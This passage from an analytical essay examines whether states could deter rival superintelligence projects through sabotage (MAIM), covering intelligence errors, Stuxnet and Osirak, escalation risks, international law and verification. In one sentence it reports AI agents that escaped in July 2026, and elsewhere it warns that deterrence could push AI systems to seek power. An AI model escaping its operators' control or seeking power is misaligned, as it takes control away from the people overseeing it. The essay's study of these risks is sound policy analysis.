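
δ × [w(1) − w(0)]

where w(1) is the state's chance of winning a war with the weapon, w(0) is its chance without it, and δ reduces the value of the gain because it comes later. If the effect is no larger than the cost of the investment, the weapon isn't worth building. If it is larger, the rival has to compare it with the cost of a preventive war. War becomes more likely as the effect grows relative to that cost, and as the rival's intelligence gets worse.

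Suppose the states are disputing something worth 100, and the weapon would raise one state's chance of winning from 20% to 70%. If δ is 0.9, the effect is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100, or 45. A rival that was certain about the project would gain by stopping it if it lost less than 45 in doing so. A rival that only suspects a project has to multiply 45 by the probability that it exists. The table assumes that preventive action always works.

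| Cost of acting | Acting pays if the chance that the project exists is above |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1% |
| 4.5 | 10% |
| 22.5 | 50% |
| more than 45 | never, even with proof |

A government that would lose little by sabotaging a rival's project can threaten sabotage more credibly, because it would be willing to carry it out. It is also more likely to act by mistake. If it acted whenever it saw a 10% chance of a secret project, and its estimates were accurate, it would be wrong about nine times out of ten. If sabotage worked only half the time, each percentage in the table would double.

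Governments could act on weak evidence about a rival's AI project because they may expect superintelligence to change the balance of power more than any earlier weapon did. The evidence may stay weak for a long time, since the experiments behind better algorithms can be very small.

*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) applies the theory to the American invasion of 2003. The United States expected to win easily, as it had in 1991, whereas a nuclear-armed Iraq would have been almost impossible to attack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration treated even a small chance of an Iraqi bomb as intolerable. This attitude, which became known as the "one percent doctrine", corresponds to the first row of the table. Iraq turned out to have no nuclear programme.

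North Korea did have a nuclear weapons program, but the United States did not invade. Debs and Monteiro explain that North Korea could inflict heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons alone. A North Korean bomb would also change less, because the United States already had few good options there. A physical attack on China, which has nuclear weapons, would risk heavy losses too, so MAIM is more credible when it relies on milder kinds of sabotage.

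The political scientist David Lake, replying to them in the same exchange, accepts much of this theory but blames the Iraq war on bias and self-delusion. He argues that US leaders ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. If he is right, better intelligence will not always prevent a mistaken attack, because leaders may not believe it.

### What sabotage offers when a treaty is out of reach

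MAIM's greatest strength is that it requires little cooperation from the other side. A government can begin without trusting its rival, sending inspectors or signing an agreement. No council can veto its decision, and a country that stays outside every treaty is as exposed to the threat of sabotage as any other. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty.

MAIM could also work on a government that doesn't want a treaty. Reassurance won't restrain leaders who see little danger in AI and expect to win the race, but they may still hold back if they expect to lose the project and the money they spent on it. In the prisoner's dilemma based on the model by Abraham and colleagues, a penalty above 2 for defecting made restraint the best choice whatever the other country did. MAIM could impose that penalty without the target's consent.

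Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a path to an agreement. States would start with their own spies and threats, then discuss redlines to avoid accidental attacks. A country that did not want to be sabotaged by mistake would then have a reason to accept verification. For example, if its rival would act whenever it put the chance of a secret project above 10%, and inspections lowered the rival's estimate from 20% to 5%, the rival would no longer have reason to sabotage it. The ability to disable forbidden projects would also make an agreement enforceable, and wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt that nobody can enforce.

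The months before the Iraq war offer some support for this. Under the threat of invasion, Saddam Hussein agreed in September 2002 to admit United Nations inspectors for the first time in nearly four years. But the inspections produced ambiguous results, and the United States, which wanted proof that Iraq had disarmed, invaded the following March.

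## Would sabotage delay a rival without starting a war?

Sabotage could probably delay a rival's AI project, but past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that the delay might be short and that the rival might return more determined. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage alone would stop a bid for AI dominance. Critics doubt that a government would notice such a bid in time, or that its rival would believe the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several of these critics in September 2025, with mixed success.

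### Could a government tell that its rival was close?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM requires each government to know how far the other has progressed, and that neither will. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to develop than the leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

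A government could misjudge a rival's progress in either direction. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for an attempt to rush to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough until it was too late.

False alarms could outnumber correct ones. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 5% of years, and an intelligence agency recognises 80% of these bids but also mistakes ordinary growth for a bid in 10% of the other years. Over a century, the agency would detect about four of the five real bids and raise about 9.5 false alarms, so about 70% of its alarms would be wrong.

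Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, since a frightened government can misjudge its rival under any policy. But each misjudgement does more harm if the government's policy is to attack when it sees a threat, so MAIM adds to the danger even though it isn't the only source.

The evidence from 2026 favours Arnold. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement without the company's help, perhaps while the company's government spread false information to make the project look less advanced.

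Spying can also make the rivalry worse, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggests that theft could be a mild form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would give the country that is behind less reason to attack, but it would also put a dangerous model in another government's hands.

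### Is there a clear line, and does it come early enough?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the line that triggers a response. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line. The other side must be able to monitor the line and say clearly where it is.

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, for example thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. MIRI considers this about the latest point at which a government could react. AI systems that write ordinary software already have many of the skills needed for AI research, so a company could move from permitted to forbidden work very quickly. A company could also approach the line through what strategists call *salami slicing*, a series of small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.

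Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. Whether that is enough time depends on how long the recursion takes. If a government needed three months to recognise a recursion and two more to decide what to do, it would have seven months left to act if the recursion took a year, but a four-month recursion would end before the government had decided.

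Later events have supported the worry about salami slicing. METR guesses that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. People were still involved, so nobody had crossed Hendrycks's line, but Anthropic had moved towards it through its ordinary work.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they argue that a threat can work without an exact line. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO member shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no member ever would. A vague threat can therefore restrain a cautious rival, but the vagueness doesn't help the government making the threat decide when to carry it out.

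Hendrycks and his co-authors would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would then make the line easier to monitor. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and it can't see the activity until the threat has secured inspections. Spies can provide some information at the start, but the threat would be least reliable in those early years, when it would be needed to persuade the rival to accept inspections.

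MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments can see these much more easily and would have more time to respond. But such a line would also delay useful AI, as a strict treaty would.

### How long would the damage last?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. MIRI adds that developers save copies of their models during training, so they can return to the last good copy after an attack.

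Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects still need billions of dollars of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, and that a powerful state could block the fragile supply chains for months or years. This is a good answer for the biggest projects. It also means that the delay depends mostly on how quickly the victim can replace its chips, since Finke found that the fastest frontier data centre took only about four months to build.

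An attack would have to be very thorough to cause a long delay. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of the chips in a four-month training run, the remaining chips could finish it about two weeks late.

Destroying chips also leaves the knowledge of how to use them intact. If a country lost half its chips and could not replace them, better algorithms could make up for the loss in less than five months if they improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. At the 1.9-fold yearly rate that Patel and Han found for published methods, it would take about thirteen months. The delay would be longer if losing the chips also slowed research on algorithms.

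In war games that MIRI's analyst took part in or observed, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and players in a game may take risks that real leaders would not.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even if a rival refused to stop, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is a much weaker claim than saying MAIM would prevent a bid for dominance.

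Delay also helps only if people use the time well. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a long period of deterrence could make AI itself more dangerous, because each country would want systems that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals, which might encourage those systems to seek power. The paper also predicts that any such regime would be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will eventually let smaller projects do the same work.

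### What happened after Stuxnet and Osirak

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ widely. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at eighteen months to two years, though some experts were more sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while the worm was supposed to be limiting it, and Barzashka concluded that the attack might even have helped Iran in the end.

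Jon Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, also thought the effects were limited. Lindsay took the operation's complexity as evidence that cyberattacks favour strong states over weak ones. Under MAIM, the United States and China would have the resources for such an operation, but each would be attacking another strong state.

The officials may have had better information than the academics, but they also had a reason to present the operation as a success. Even if their estimate is right, it concerns the pace of the programme and doesn't show that Iran would otherwise have built a bomb in that time.

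Israel's attack on Osirak is a stronger warning. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed this French-built reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used newly available Iraqi sources to show that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

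Braut-Hegghammer's account distinguishes the immediate loss of equipment from the long-term risk, which supporters of sabotage sometimes conflate. Losing the equipment set Iraq back, but the long-term risk grew because Iraq then cared more about the project and hid it better. Nobody can know, however, what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor.

Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected reactor in Syria appears to have succeeded, since Syria never rebuilt the reactor. But Syria had few resources and had relied on foreign help, whereas the United States and China have ample money and expertise. Like Iraq, they would be able to try again, and they would be far more capable of succeeding.

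### Would the rival believe the threat?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that MAIM's threat isn't credible. Mazarr restates the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without nuclear weapons, neither rival could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. A country might also expect to reach superintelligence before it was attacked, and then use it to prevent the attack.

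The sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja discuss would not require hitting hundreds of targets if a few huge data centres did most of the important work, so critics may overstate the difficulty. But the threat of such attacks would give a project's owner a reason to spread that work across more sites.

The RAND researchers also observed that a country ends up about equally badly off whether it halts a project or loses it to sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would become more severe if the rival persisted. This does make trying riskier, but MIRI points out that it also shifts the strategy from *deterrence by denial*, which threatens to make the project fail, to *deterrence by punishment*, which threatens to damage other things the rival values. Strategists often consider punishment less stable. If sabotage can only delay a project, MAIM has to rely increasingly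 on punishment.

A country can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of vague American threat as evidence that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. This example weakens their argument, because a threat that protects American power stations could also protect American data centres.

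Delaney has put numbers on the argument, with China as the country threatening sabotage:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China acts and delays the American project by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

The same figures imply a 17% chance that China would act effectively and the United States would refuse to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). War would be most likely in that case, though not certain. There would be two such confrontations for every three cases in which the threat worked. The estimates are one person's judgement, and small changes to them would change the ratio considerably.

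These numbers depend more on leaders' beliefs than on any fact about AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. On this view, the leader may be more likely to attack than the laggard, whereas MAIM's supporters usually worry about a laggard attacking the leader.

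A later version of the study, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), finds that the risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. This is a problem for MAIM because leaders will believe a threat of sabotage only if they take superintelligence very seriously, and taking it that seriously also makes them more willing to go to war over it.

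Mazarr hopes that they will never reach that point. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give one country total control. He wrote this in early 2026, before progress sped up that summer. The steps since then have been large, but they have not yet given any country the power to disarm another.

### How sabotage could turn into war

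Even a failed attack can start a conflict, and so can the expectation of one. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. The RAND researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both governments would watch for signs of danger that they could not interpret reliably.

A government that expected sabotage might suspect an attack whenever a data centre caught fire or a training run failed, even though both also happen by accident. AI agents could cause similar confusion. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 had entered a Chinese laboratory's computers, Beijing might have concluded that Washington had sent them. The two governments' new incident channel could help in such a case, if someone answers it and the other side believes the explanation.

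The victim of sabotage could also blame the wrong country. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of competing. If Russia secretly attacked an American data centre, the United States might suspect China, its main competitor, and retaliate against it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work without attribution, since a sabotaged project fails no matter who sabotaged it. That is true when the goal is denial, but their escalation ladder needs attribution. A mild attack can serve as a warning only if the victim knows who carried it out and why. A victim that thinks the attack was an accident won't take it as a warning, and one that thinks it is the start of something larger may respond with much more force.

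Rendall and colleagues add that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems in a hidden cyberattack, so both sides might expect to win. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), sees a possible benefit in this uncertainty. A commander who can't be sure that any complex operation will work may be less willing to begin one. That restraint is most likely in peacetime, when waiting carries little risk, but in a crisis the same doubt could make a government afraid to wait.

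Such a crisis seems most likely over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a war there more likely. Delaney thinks attacks on data centres in America would seem less extreme if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes offer only limited reassurance that sabotage would not start a war. Neither Stuxnet nor the attacks in Iraq and Syria led directly to a full-scale war, but all three targets were weaker states without nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither did. This suggests that governments are cautious about attacking a large power, which makes war less likely but also makes MAIM's threat less credible.

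Hendrycks and Khoja reply more generally that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous anyway and that MAIM would make it more orderly. Whether they are right depends on what governments would do without it. If governments would attack in panic, agreed lines and gradual responses would be an improvement. If they would mostly keep to spying and export controls, as they seem to have done so far, MAIM would introduce a reason for war that they don't currently act on.

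### Protecting a project can help or hurt

A country that fears sabotage will probably try to make its AI projects harder to attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attacker: protect the project, threaten retaliation, or reassure the attacker that it has less to fear. Threatening retaliation works poorly against secret sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish, which makes protection more attractive.

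Several RAND researchers recommend resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. It does not propose winning the AI race or slowing it down. Mazarr's similar plan, Resilient Equilibrium, combines resilience with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes.

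MAIM advises states to keep AI projects vulnerable. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike the basis of stability. Hendrycks and Khoja consider comparisons with nuclear deterrence unhelpful, because MAIM aims to stop a project before it produces a weapon. The two cases do differ, but Mazarr's point about incentives still applies, because a state that can strike successfully only while its rival is vulnerable has a reason to strike early.

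Resilience against sabotage can make arms control harder to verify. Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry as well as strengthening them. A country could build spare data centres and reinforce them while still declaring every one, but any it hid would be the kind of capacity that inspectors have most trouble finding.

### What international law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. It allows force with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China both have a veto in the Council, so it would never authorise an attack on either.

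Training an AI model is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war and that sabotage would then be self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. That may happen, but current law gives their argument little support.

Many lawyers accept *anticipatory self-defence*, the use of force against an attack that is about to happen. Others think the UN Charter requires a state to wait until the attack begins. The usual test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A state would not meet this test by citing a superintelligence that its rival might have ready in six months and might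 never use to attack.

In 2002 the US government argued that the concept of an imminent threat had to be adapted to weapons that give little warning. Some lawyers would also let a state act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if the attack is further off. These are the best legal arguments for sabotaging an AI project, but they still require evidence that the rival intends to attack. Most states reject a general right to stop threats that have not yet formed. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osirak.

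The threat could be illegal too. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. An open threat to bomb data centres might therefore violate the UN Charter even if nobody carried it out, but keeping the threat secret would prevent it from deterring anyone.

Lawyers disagree more about cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual*, written by international experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of physical force. Some of the experts thought the damage from Stuxnet was serious enough to be an armed attack, which could have entitled Iran to respond with force. The experts as a group could not agree on how to treat operations that cause severe disruption without physical damage. Much sabotage of AI might fall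 into this category, such as an operation that ruined a training run but left the chips unharmed.

Milder operations may still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, normally including whether to develop a technology. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that involves neither force nor coercion can still be illegal. France holds that such an operation can violate its sovereignty if it has harmful effects on French territory, while Britain has said that no separate rule of sovereignty applies in cyberspace.

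Sabotage would have a firmer legal basis under a treaty than under MAIM, where the target has broken no promise. If a country had promised not to train models above a limit and then did so, the other parties could respond with *countermeasures*, which are normally illegal acts that the law permits in response to a violation. Countermeasures can't include force, so they might cover a limited cyber operation but not a missile strike. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further by having countries consent to "protective actions" in advance. Lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still count if the country withdrew it before the attack.

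### Would the threat bring a rival to the table?

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would delay a rival without starting a war, because both sides would rather accept inspections than fear a mistaken attack. Delaney agrees that both would have an interest in verification once mutual deterrence existed, because without it each would be tempted to break out first.

Iran's history offers evidence both for and against this view. The Stuxnet worm became public in 2010, and Iran still accepted strict inspections in the nuclear deal of 2015. Economic sanctions probably influenced that decision more than the sabotage did, but the sabotage did not make agreement impossible. Israel and the United States damaged Iran's nuclear programme when they bombed its sites in June 2025, but Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to its most highly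 enriched uranium, so the attackers knew much less about what remained of the programme.

Inspectors would use a list of declared data centres to find the sites, but an attacker could use the same list to choose targets. If both governments were preparing to sabotage each other, what inspectors learned would be more useful in a conflict, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, a large enough advantage of that kind makes an agreement impossible. The danger of sabotage might also make going without an agreement worse, which would strengthen the case for reaching one. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

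Reassuring rivals could reduce the danger without adding to the threat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could say so publicly, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, and set up internal procedures that make misuse harder.

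They admit that such promises would be hard to believe if everyone were certain the United States would soon be overwhelmingly powerful. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage, and a restrained one might lose the next election. But a rival will probably be less certain. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI can bring total dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The chance of all three is 12.5%. If American reassurance cut the chance of such a threat to 20%, the total would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to make a preventive attack seem pointless.

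To make openness safer, a treaty on AI could forbid sabotage of declared data centres that were keeping to the limits, just as earlier arms control treaties protected spy satellites. Only undeclared or non-compliant sites would be exposed to protective actions. A government would still have to trust its rival to respect the rule in a crisis, when the list of declared sites would be most useful to an attacker.
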